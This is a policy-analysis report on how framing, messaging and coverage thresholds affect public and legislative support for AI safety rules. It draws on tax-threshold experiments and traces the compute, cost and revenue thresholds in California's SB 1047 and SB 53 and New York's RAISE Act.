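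The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) also overstates one result by claiming majority support for data centres with guardrails. More than 70 per cent of respondents chose them over unregulated data centres when a ban was not an option. When a ban was an option, 47 per cent chose data centres with guardrails, including 44 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

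The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight "framings". The questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the range does not measure the effect of wording alone. Support also depended on the alternative offered. Guardrails beat no regulation by 70 points, but required safety reviews beat voluntary ones by 43 points, and standards set by government beat those set by companies by 38.

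A sponsor of an AI ban could accurately quote 63 per cent support from this poll, and an opponent could accurately quote 21 per cent. Which figure is more useful to a legislator depends on the reversion point, the policy that would apply if the ban failed. The 63 per cent figure is the better guide if AI would go unregulated, and the 21 per cent figure is better if a law requiring guardrails is already in force.

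### Messages about AI itself

Campaigners can also change how people see the technology without changing how they describe the rule. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested this in a nationally representative online survey. Some respondents read a sentence saying AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent after the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent after the alarming one and 58 per cent among people who read neither. Pictures of virtual assistants, robots or menacing film machines had no effect by themselves.

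The four-point difference is much smaller than the 37-point difference in California, but Bingaman and colleagues used a weak treatment, a single sentence, and measured support for AI rather than for a rule. Respondents in the Chamber's poll read several one-sided claims about a bill that many of them probably knew little about.

Messages about AI can also change support for regulating it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read different accounts of AI's effect on the environment. People who read a positive account became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Opponents of a bill could therefore weaken support for it by promoting AI's environmental benefits, without mentioning the bill.

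Some critics worry that talk of human extinction draws attention away from problems such as discrimination. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested this in experiments that showed people five headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Headlines about existential risk did not distract people from immediate harms, so sponsors who emphasise catastrophe probably don't undermine support for rules on nearer problems.

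### Emails and lobbying

The same kinds of message have been much harder to test on legislators. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. They randomly varied whether an email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank (the control). They also varied whether it stressed technological competition or ethics. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent.

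These are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with a story. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The experiment did not measure opinions or votes, so an office that clicked on a story about AI might still oppose bills to regulate it.

Schiff and Schiff write that one of the stories in their study was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Ethical messages drew as much engagement as economic ones, regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more responsive, which suggests that information is most welcome when an issue is new.

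Experiments that measured public positions found much less. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators research on bills about veterans or higher education. The experiments measured whether legislators cosponsored a bill or, in three of the four, tweeted in support. None found a significant effect. In the last one, no legislator tweeted, whether or not the lobbyist had contacted them.

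The veterans experiment is the most revealing because a legislative staffer gave some members the same information the lobbyist gave. The staffer's briefings raised support by about four points after adjustment for the bills' popularity, while the lobbyist's had no detectable effect. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trusted the staffer more. Both briefed members in person, so the result doesn't depend on members opening emails.

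Neither study rules out that information could influence AI rules. The lobbyists arrived after sponsors had largely settled the bills' contents, and Camp and colleagues note that lobbying may matter more during drafting and amendment. Legislators choose thresholds and exemptions at those stages. The veterans and education bills also concerned more familiar subjects than AI.

### When AI rules divide the parties

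How legislators describe an AI problem can affect which party supports the solution. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict: the definition of the problem, the policy tool, the participants in the debate, and the bill's policy area. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, only about 2 per cent of those they contacted, and studied AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. The case studies covered only enacted laws, so they leave out bills that partisan conflict killed.

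In the survey of legislators, 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation of AI. The gap was 29 points, compared with 5 points in AIPI's 2026 poll of voters, in which 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans chose guardrails over no regulation. Part of the difference may come from the alternatives offered. The legislators could choose less formal oversight, and 53 per cent of the Republicans did, while only 8 per cent wanted the industry to regulate itself.

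Idaho legislators avoided a partisan split over the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Supporters of a 2019 bill first argued that the software could introduce racial bias, which opponents disputed. The sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. He also agreed to remove a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, but the bill still required its documents to be made public. It passed unanimously. Because the argument and the terms changed together, it is impossible to tell which change won over the opponents.

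In Illinois, a law on AI in job interviews met more opposition when legislators added a reporting duty. The original 2019 law passed with support from both parties. It required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their interview videos and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, yet a small group of Republicans voted against it, and some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses. Even a duty to report can therefore meet partisan resistance, though these reports concerned race, which already divided the parties.

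A stricter rule can divide legislators less than a milder one. A 2021 Colorado law required insurers to test and report on the AI systems they use in pricing. Democrats passed it on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics appeared. The next year, a bill that temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring facial recognition tools won some Republican votes. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour, and two witnesses testified against. The academics may have helped, but the bill also faced less organised opposition and placed its main restrictions on public bodies rather than private companies.

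## Coverage thresholds and public support

No published experiment appears to have varied the coverage threshold of an AI rule, so the strongest evidence on how thresholds affect public support comes from taxation and applies to AI rules only by analogy. In some tax studies, researchers told people how few taxpayers fall above a threshold, and in others they moved the threshold itself.

A threshold can change support because of what people learn from it, and moving it can win some supporters and lose others. Suppose a government proposes an annual tax on personal wealth above £500,000. A woman whose house and savings are worth £600,000 learns that she would have to pay. A tenant without savings learns that he would not, and that those who would can probably afford it. A campaigner against inequality learns how much of the country's wealth the tax would reach. Raising the threshold to £2 million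 would please the homeowner and might please the tenant, but it could disappoint the campaigner.

### Telling people who pays the estate tax

The US estate tax is a federal tax on what people leave when they die, and only very large estates owe it. Many Americans believe it is far more common. *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) cites polling in which 49 per cent thought most families have to pay it and 31 per cent thought few do.

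Kuziemko and colleagues tested how people respond to information about inequality and taxes. Between January 2011 and August 2012, they recruited about 4,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do short online tasks for pay. About half saw interactive material on income inequality, a chart of economic growth and top tax rates, and a slide explaining that the estate tax affects only the largest 0.1 per cent of estates. The rest went straight to the survey questions.

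Among people who did not see the material, 17 per cent wanted to raise the estate tax, and support was 36 points higher among those who did. The material raised support for higher taxes on millionaires by only five points, from 74 per cent, and for a higher minimum wage by three points, from 69 per cent. It had no detectable effect on support for food stamps or for a tax credit for low-paid workers.

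Because the estate tax slide was part of a longer presentation, the researchers ran a follow-up with 1,777 new respondents and showed the treated groups only information on the estate tax. One version kept the original slide, including a picture of a mansion and the claim that the tax helps "level the playing field". The other gave the facts in four dry sentences. The table adds each version's estimated effect to the figures for people who saw neither.

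| What respondents saw | Knew what share of people who die are subject to the tax | Wanted to raise the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the estate tax | 12% | 21% |
| Four neutral sentences | about 50% | about 32% |
| Mansion and appeal to fairness | about 44% | about 50% |

People learned slightly more from the neutral sentences than from the slide, but far fewer changed their minds. Support rose by about 11 points from knowing how few people pay, and by another 18 from the picture and the appeal to fairness. A campaigner who only states a threshold should expect a gain closer to 11 points.

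The effect also faded. A month after one round of the original experiment, 145 of its 1,039 respondents answered the questions again. Among them, the material had first raised support for a higher estate tax by 34 points, but the effect was now 20 points. The article's introduction calls the effect "virtually unchanged", which is too generous for a drop of about two-fifths. The later estimate also has a margin of error of about 18 points because so few people responded.

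The samples were younger, better educated and more liberal than the American public, though reweighting the main results to match a national poll made little difference. Of the people who saw the long presentation, 20 per cent quit, compared with 9 per cent of the others. In the follow-up, the quit rates were almost equal and the effects were still large.

Kuziemko and colleagues attribute the unusual result for the estate tax to how mistaken the public was about that tax. People knew more about other policies, so facts about those policies were less likely to be new to them and change their opinions. In an earlier pilot, for example, respondents guessed that the highest earners paid 29 per cent of their income in income tax, close to the actual 26 per cent.

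The slide gave the share of estates that pay the tax. A 2017 HuffPost/YouGov poll tested the threshold instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *People like the estate tax a whole lot more when they learn*. Of the half of respondents who learned that the tax affects only estates worth more than $5 million, 46 per cent wanted to keep it, compared with 27 per cent of the other half. In the same poll, 63 per cent believed that the tax fell mainly on poor and middle-class families, so the $5 million figure probably corrected a mistake about who pays.

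### When knowing the threshold is not enough

*Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal* casts doubt on the idea that opposition to the estate tax comes from ignorance. It finds that most well-informed people in both parties want to abolish the tax. Democrats are more likely to favour repeal if they know less, but Republicans favour it regardless of how much they know. The study also finds that standard surveys exaggerate how misinformed people are.

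These findings are compatible with the experiments. Fewer than half of the HuffPost/YouGov respondents who learned about the $5 million threshold wanted to keep the tax, so a fact can raise support for a rule by 19 points without producing a majority. The two kinds of research also make different comparisons. Well-informed people differ from others in education, income and interest in politics, whereas the experiments gave the information to randomly selected respondents.

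*Public attitudes to a wealth tax* (Rowlingson, Sood and Tu, 2021) describes an earlier British experiment in which researchers told people about wealth inequality and how few people pay inheritance tax. The information changed opinions very little, and in some cases lowered support for the tax. This may be because people resist information when they sense someone is trying to persuade them.

Some opponents may also object to the tax no matter who pays it. Rowlingson and colleagues cite a British study in which opposition to inheritance tax was highest among unskilled workers and the unemployed, who were the least likely to owe it. In the United States, some of the most effective arguments against the estate tax were stories about hard-working people who wanted to provide for their children. Raising the threshold does not address that objection. Likewise, people who think governments should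 not regulate technology at all would probably oppose an AI rule even if it covered only a few giant companies.

### Moving the threshold

The studies above gave people facts about an existing tax. Schechtl and Tisch (2023), in *Tax principles, policy feedback and self-interest*, varied the threshold of a hypothetical wealth tax to find out whether a different threshold would be more popular. In March 2022, 4,519 adults in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom each rated three proposals from −5 (opposition) to +5 (support). The researchers randomly varied the tax-free amount (0.5, 1 or 2 million in the local currency), the tax rate and the treatment of married couples.

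Raising the tax-free amount from half a million to either one or two million increased the average rating by a little over half a point. The tax rate and the treatment of couples had much smaller effects. Respondents liked the half-million version least but had no clear favourite among the others. The public may therefore object to a threshold that seems too low but care little how far above that level lawmakers set it.

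Predicted support turned negative among respondents whose own wealth exceeded the tax-free amount. Income showed no such pattern, so the drop came from people who would owe the tax rather than from the well-off in general. Schechtl and Tisch suspect that self-interest is the main reason people prefer a higher threshold, but they acknowledge that their data cannot separate self-interest from the belief that only those able to pay should be taxed.

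Self-interest can hardly explain the whole effect. Only 6 per cent of German respondents, 9 per cent of British respondents and 13 per cent of American respondents reported wealth above half a million. If nobody else had cared about the threshold, this group would have had to raise its ratings by more than five points, half the length of the scale, to move the overall average by half a point. Some people who would have owed nothing under any version probably preferred the higher threshold too. They may have hoped to become richer, or thought that someone with half a million should not have to pay.

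A smaller experiment in Luxembourg gave less consistent results. Olivera and Van Kerm (2022), in *Public support for tax policies in COVID-19 times*, asked 802 residents about a one-off wealth tax to help pay for the pandemic. The tax applied to wealth above €2 million or €4 million, at one of four rates. Support was 75 per cent for a 0.5 per cent tax on wealth above €4 million. For a 2 per cent tax, support was 52 per cent with the €4 million threshold and 38 per cent with the €2 million threshold.

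The last two proposals differ only in the threshold, and support was 14 points lower for the one with the lower threshold. The gap shrinks to about 7.5 points once the researchers account for differences between the respondents. At the 0.5 per cent rate, lowering the threshold had no statistically significant effect, and at 1.5 per cent, estimated support was higher with the lower threshold. Each version had only about 100 respondents, all volunteers who had answered a publicity campaign, so much of this variation could be chance.

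Lowering the threshold also increased the total burden. The researchers estimated that the 2 per cent tax would raise €2.3 billion with the lower threshold and €1.4 billion with the higher one. Across the versions of the tax, support fell as expected revenue rose. People may therefore have disliked the total burden as much as the number of people who would pay it.

### How people choose a threshold

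In July 2020, Rowlingson and colleagues asked 2,243 British adults where a wealth tax should start and told them how many people would pay at each threshold. Everyone saw the same options, so the survey was not an experiment.

| Tax wealth above | Who would pay | Chose this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| £250,000 | Wealthiest 25%, about 17 million people | 18% |
| £500,000 | Wealthiest 10%, about 7 million people | 36% |
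| £2 million | Wealthiest 1%, about 700,000 people | 31% |

Self-interest influenced some of these choices. Among social-housing tenants, 23 per cent chose the lowest threshold, compared with 13 per cent of people who owned their homes outright. Choices also varied by region, with 40 per cent choosing £2 million in the East of England and 20 per cent in the North East, where property is cheaper. One focus group participant said that in London "a million pound property is nothing".

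However, people also considered whether those above the threshold could afford the tax, and made allowances when wealth was a poor sign of that. Higher-income groups preferred a £2 million threshold because they thought anyone with that much could comfortably pay. The survey then described someone with a £2 million house, an income of £30,000 and a tax bill of £20,000. Although this person would be among the wealthiest 1 per cent, 42 per cent of respondents supported letting people in that position pay less.

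Training compute could be a poor measure of how much money a developer has. A university that uses donated chips might cross a compute threshold while having little money for compliance, and a profitable company that trains smaller models might stay below it. If voters care mainly about which developers can afford to comply, they may find a revenue threshold fairer than a compute threshold, even if compute is a better guide to what a model can do.

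### What carries over to AI

Self-interest should matter much less for AI thresholds than for the wealth tax, where support clearly dropped among people above the threshold. A national survey of 2,000 people would probably include nobody who runs a company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so its results would not show a similar drop.

People would have views about who should bear the burden of complying with an AI rule. A high coverage threshold could reassure those who worry that the rule would harm small firms or eliminate jobs. If support for AI rules follows the same pattern as support for the wealth tax, it would rise until the threshold was high enough to exempt small firms, then change little as the threshold rose further.

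Concern about safety could instead increase support for a lower threshold. Exempting a millionaire from a wealth tax reduces government revenue but endangers nobody, whereas a model exempt from an AI rule might cause the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. A high threshold could therefore look like a loophole. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred safety to innovation by 12 points, which suggests that some would accept a lower threshold to cover more models. The tax studies cannot show whether this concern would outweigh sympathy for small firms.

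Publicising the threshold is most likely to raise support if people overestimate how many companies a rule covers, but nobody seems to have measured what they believe. Stating the threshold could make a large difference if voters fear that ordinary businesses will have to comply, as the California Chamber of Commerce encouraged them to by using the phrase "small startup companies", though it would tell them little if they already assume that AI laws apply mainly to large technology companies. A pollster could find out by asking people to guess how many companies the rule covers before asking whether they support it.

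### Numbers without a familiar scale

A threshold can influence people only if they understand roughly what it means. Most adults know what a house costs, so they can tell that a $5 million estate is large. Annual revenue of $500 million is harder to picture, but people can compare it with a business they know. It is a thousand times the revenue of a café with sales of $500,000 a year.

A reader without technical knowledge can't tell whether training a chatbot takes more than 10²⁶ operations or far fewer. The notation can also make differences between thresholds look smaller than they are. A limit of 10²⁶ is ten times as high as one of 10²⁵, but someone who compares only the exponents sees an increase from 25 to 26, or 4 per cent.

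A pollster could put the number in more familiar terms. The table extends the earlier example of 10,000 chips running together, with an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

| Way of stating the threshold | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 12 days | 116 days |
| Cost of renting the chips | $5.6 million | $56 million |

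The tenfold difference is now obvious, but support could depend on whether the thresholds are translated into money or computing time. The lower threshold might seem harsh when described as $5.6 million, which could sound within reach of a startup. The same threshold described as twelve days on 10,000 chips might sound like something only a giant company could manage.

Even a threshold set in familiar units doesn't tell people how many fall above it. Americans use dollars every day, yet only 12 per cent of Kuziemko and colleagues' untreated respondents picked the right share of people subject to the estate tax from seven options, when random guessing would have produced 14 per cent. It therefore helped that Rowlingson and colleagues stated how many people would pay at each threshold. The equivalent for an AI rule would be the number of developers covered, which people would need to know whether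 the threshold was set in revenue or compute.

The options listed may also influence people who cannot judge a number. Rowlingson and colleagues warn that respondents often choose the middle of a range, as the largest group did when it picked £500,000. If a pollster offered 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, the most popular answer might be 10²⁶. It might be 10²⁵ if the options were 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so neither result would be good evidence of what the public wants.

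A split-sample experiment comparing 10²⁵ with 10²⁶ would avoid this problem, because each person would see only one threshold. Within each half, some people could see only the number of operations, and others could also see how many developers the rule covers and roughly what it costs to train a model that large. If the threshold changed support only among people who saw the extra information, that would mean people care about the rule's reach but can't infer it from the number. If the threshold made no difference even among them, lawmakers could choose between the two on technical grounds with little risk to public support.

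## Compute, cost and revenue thresholds in American state bills

Legislators in California and New York have changed the coverage thresholds of their AI safety bills several times since 2024. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) combined training compute with training cost, and it passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, combined compute with company revenue and became law in September 2025. New York has since adopted the same revenue threshold. The different outcomes can't be confidently credited to the thresholds, because each bill's other terms also changed and some of the votes are evidence against that explanation.

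### How SB 1047 gained a dollar line

Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed that spring covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Under the benchmark clause, a developer that used better algorithms to reach the same performance with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would still have had to comply. But the clause also made it harder for developers to know whether a model was covered, because the duties began before training, when a developer can count the operations it plans to use but can only guess at test scores.

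The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. By June, amendments had removed the benchmark clause and added a cost condition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a covered model now had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet). Because a model had to meet both conditions, the cost condition could only reduce the bill's coverage.

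Supporters said the dollar threshold would protect small companies. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said the vast majority of AI startups would have few or no new duties. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Wiener made the same argument.

In June 2024 the bill probably covered no existing model. The committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the threshold, so legislators could vote for the bill expecting its duties to apply only to future models. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited a projection that some models would use roughly 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023. If the largest models of 2023 used about 10²⁵ operations, those of 2026 would use about 10²⁷, which is above the bill's threshold. A fixed compute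 threshold therefore covers more models as developers use more compute.

SB 1047 also had a threshold for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. An early version set it at 25 per cent of the original training compute. The June amendments changed it to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a later version, according to the law firm Pillsbury, also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model beyond the threshold became responsible for the result. Below it, the original developer remained responsible, so raising the threshold shifted duties from companies that fine-tuned models to the original developers.

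The fine-tuning threshold was nearly a third of the compute needed to train a covered model, and the Assembly committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount, could begin to change a model's behaviour.

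### What 10²⁶ operations cost

To convert operations into dollars, a developer needs to know how fast its chips work and what they cost to rent:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N}{s \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

Here *N* is the number of operations, *s* is the chip's rated speed in operations per second, *u* is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and *p* is the rental price per hour. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

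The earlier estimate of $56 million for 10²⁶ operations was based on chips that each complete 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost $2 an hour. In practice, chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10²⁶ operations take 69.4 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. A training run of that size can therefore cost more or less than the $100 million threshold, depending on how efficiently the chips run.

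SB 1047's June definition required developers to make a reasonable assessment using average market prices, but it did not specify how to convert an hourly price into a price per operation, which left room for disagreement. A developer that assumed 40 per cent efficiency and a market price of $1.40 an hour would calculate a cost of $97 million and conclude that the bill did not cover its model.

The two thresholds also diverge as computing gets cheaper. The table starts from $139 million and assumes, for illustration, that the cost of an operation halves every two years.

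| Years from the start | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Operations a model must exceed to be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 0.72 × 10²⁶ | 1.00 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10²⁶ | 1.44 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10²⁶ | 2.88 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 | $17 million | 5.76 × 10²⁶ | 5.76 × 10²⁶ |

At first the compute threshold determines which models are covered. After about a year, 10²⁶ operations cost less than $100 million, and from then on only the dollar threshold determines coverage. By the sixth year, a developer can use more than five times the original number of operations without being covered. SB 1047 would also have raised the dollar threshold with inflation from 2026, allowing developers to use even more operations without being covered.

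The Assembly committee's 2025 analyses, which explained the bills to legislators, mistakenly describe 10²⁶ as a number of operations per second. The bills set it as a total number of operations. A developer would need 100 billion chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, to perform 10²⁶ operations every second.

### The governor's objection to size

Both houses approved the final text in late August 2024, the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

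Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, questioned whether cost and compute should decide which models a law covers. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be at least as dangerous as the largest ones, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

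Lowering the threshold would have addressed the first objection but strengthened the second, because more models would have faced the same strict standards regardless of their use. Newsom seemed to want a law based on evidence of actual risk. Such a law could be more accurate, but regulators often learn how people use a model only after its release. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that lawmakers must ensure dangerous systems are developed safely, because they could not enforce limits on use against every user.

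### How SB 53 gained a revenue line

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, published in June 2025, concluded that compute thresholds may work best as an initial filter. It also recommended a way to update the thresholds and, if necessary, replace compute with another measure.

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, mainly required developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take specific precautions. In early July 2025, SB 53 covered developers of any size that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. The committee said this was meant to avoid burdening smaller startups, and that Anthropic had recently used the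 same figure in its own proposal.

The committee presented the revenue threshold as a response to the working group's doubts about compute. However, the working group had also advised against general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to show that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. It also warned that such thresholds could cover large companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. The committee required both high compute and high revenue, which excluded those companies but also excluded small developers of risky models.

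The bill changed again in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed a dozen amendments made "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the main ones.

| Term | July 2025, after committee amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue that triggers the full duties | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Developers above 10²⁶ operations but below the revenue line | No duties | Basic duties |
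| Models covered | A large developer's general-purpose models, including smaller ones | Only models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Who may change the definitions | The Attorney General, within limits | The legislature |

The changes also extended the bill to some developers, although the committee described them as narrowing it. Under the July version, a company with a very large model and revenue of $50 million had no duties. Under the September version, it had to publish a short report on each new model, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million moved from the full duties to these basic ones.

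The September text also no longer covered large developers' smaller models. Newsom signed SB 53 later that month, although he had worried about smaller, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their most advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the 2026 amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

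The change from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold matters for startups that have investors but few customers. A startup that raised $2 billion, spent $300 million of it on training and earned almost nothing would exceed New York's original spending threshold but fall far below the revenue threshold.

New York's choice is also weak evidence that legislators find $500 million the most acceptable figure. Companies and legislators wanted the two states' rules to match, so New York might have chosen $300 million if California had.

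### Three developers under five versions

Three hypothetical developers illustrate the effect of these changes. Each trains a model two years into the earlier cost example, when 10²⁶ operations cost $69 million.

- Alder uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which cost $347 million, and has annual revenue of $20 billion.
- Birch uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which cost $83 million, and has annual revenue of $20 million.
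- Cedar uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which cost $42 million, and has annual revenue of $900 million. Its efficient algorithms let its model match those trained with 10²⁶ operations.

| Bill version | Threshold | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
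| SB 53, early July 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, after 16 July 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Full duties | Basic duties | Not covered |

Every version covers Alder. Only some cover Birch, because its model just passes the compute threshold but is cheap to train, and the company is small. Only the benchmark clause covers Cedar, although Cedar could afford to comply and its model performs as well as Birch's. Changing the revenue threshold would not affect Cedar, because its model falls below the compute threshold.

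The versions also differ in the penalties Alder could face. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have been up to 10 per cent of the model's non-labour development costs, or about $35 million if computing were the only such cost. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million.

### Who may change the number

A threshold in a statute stays the same until legislators pass another law. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described two ways a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated. Better data and model designs might make models trained with 10²⁵ operations dangerous. Or models trained with 10²⁶ operations might prove harmless, and reports about them might swamp the regulator while far larger models needed its attention.

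The committee therefore proposed that a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, update SB 1047's compute thresholds every year from 2027. The final bill gave this power to the Government Operations Agency instead, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. Neither version let officials change the $100 million cost threshold.

As a result, officials could have relaxed the rule much more easily than tightened it. At the starting prices in the table, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵, the bill would have covered only models above 7.2 × 10²⁵, because smaller ones would still have cost less than $100 million. Two years later, lowering the threshold would have had no effect. But raising it to 10²⁷ would have exempted models immediately.

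SB 53's July version gave the Attorney General broader power with a similar restriction. The Attorney General had to update the definition of a large developer by 2027 and every year after that, and could replace compute with another measure, such as what a model can do. But if developers with fewer resources or less advanced models proved dangerous, the Attorney General could only report this to the legislature and propose a solution.

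The September amendments removed the Attorney General's power. Instead, California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act as first passed had no comparable mechanism, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Legislators have reasons to keep this decision for themselves. A sponsor cannot guarantee colleagues that a bill will cover only a handful of companies if an official can later change the definition. The 2024 committee also noted that the Frontier Model Division would decide both whom the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it. To make the division more accountable, the committee put it under a five-member board with seats for industry, academia and developers who publish open-source models for others to use and modify.

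Companies want to know whether a law will apply to an expensive training run before they start it. The July version of SB 53 therefore directed the Attorney General to favour definitions that developers could apply early and outsiders could verify. The bill's opponents still objected to giving the Attorney General this power, and the committee listed its removal among the changes made to address their concerns.

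Leaving updates to the legislature delays them. A proposal to lower the threshold would reopen negotiations over the original compromise, and the companies it would newly cover would have strong reason to oppose it. Annual recommendations could help by giving legislators the evidence, but legislators may ignore them.

### Did the thresholds win votes?

The Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 to 1 before the bill had a cost condition and by 30 to 9 afterwards, so the votes do not suggest that narrowing the threshold won support. The cost condition did not necessarily lose votes, because the bill had changed in many other ways and its opponents had campaigned against it all summer. But the votes do show that a narrower threshold is not enough to prevent opposition from growing.

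The bill's penalties changed over the same period. In the spring version, developers had to certify some safety claims under penalty of perjury, a crime. By late August the bill contained no criminal violations, and developers faced civil penalties only if they caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024). The institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, supported the bill. It is impossible to separate any votes these changes won or kept from those won by the cost condition.

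SB 53's early votes are even less informative about whether a revenue threshold wins support, because nobody had voted against the bill before one was added. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 without a revenue threshold, though that version mainly concerned whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Assembly Judiciary Committee then passed it 12 to 0, still without a revenue threshold, and the privacy committee passed it 10 to 0 with one.

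Newsom criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, then signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue. If narrow coverage had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The lighter duties, the smaller penalties and the report by experts he had chosen are more likely reasons he signed it, though he may also have judged that a disclosure law was less likely to give the public false confidence.

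In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic also emphasized the bill's duties more than its threshold. It welcomed disclosure requirements in place of what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and only later mentioned its approval of the exemptions for smaller companies. Anthropic had its own interest in the bill, because it already followed many of the required practices and SB 53 would make its competitors follow them too.

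Several business groups did not change their positions on SB 53 after its revenue threshold rose to $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an association of technology companies, had opposed SB 1047, and both kept their position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, but these two had already written a joint letter about them with the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

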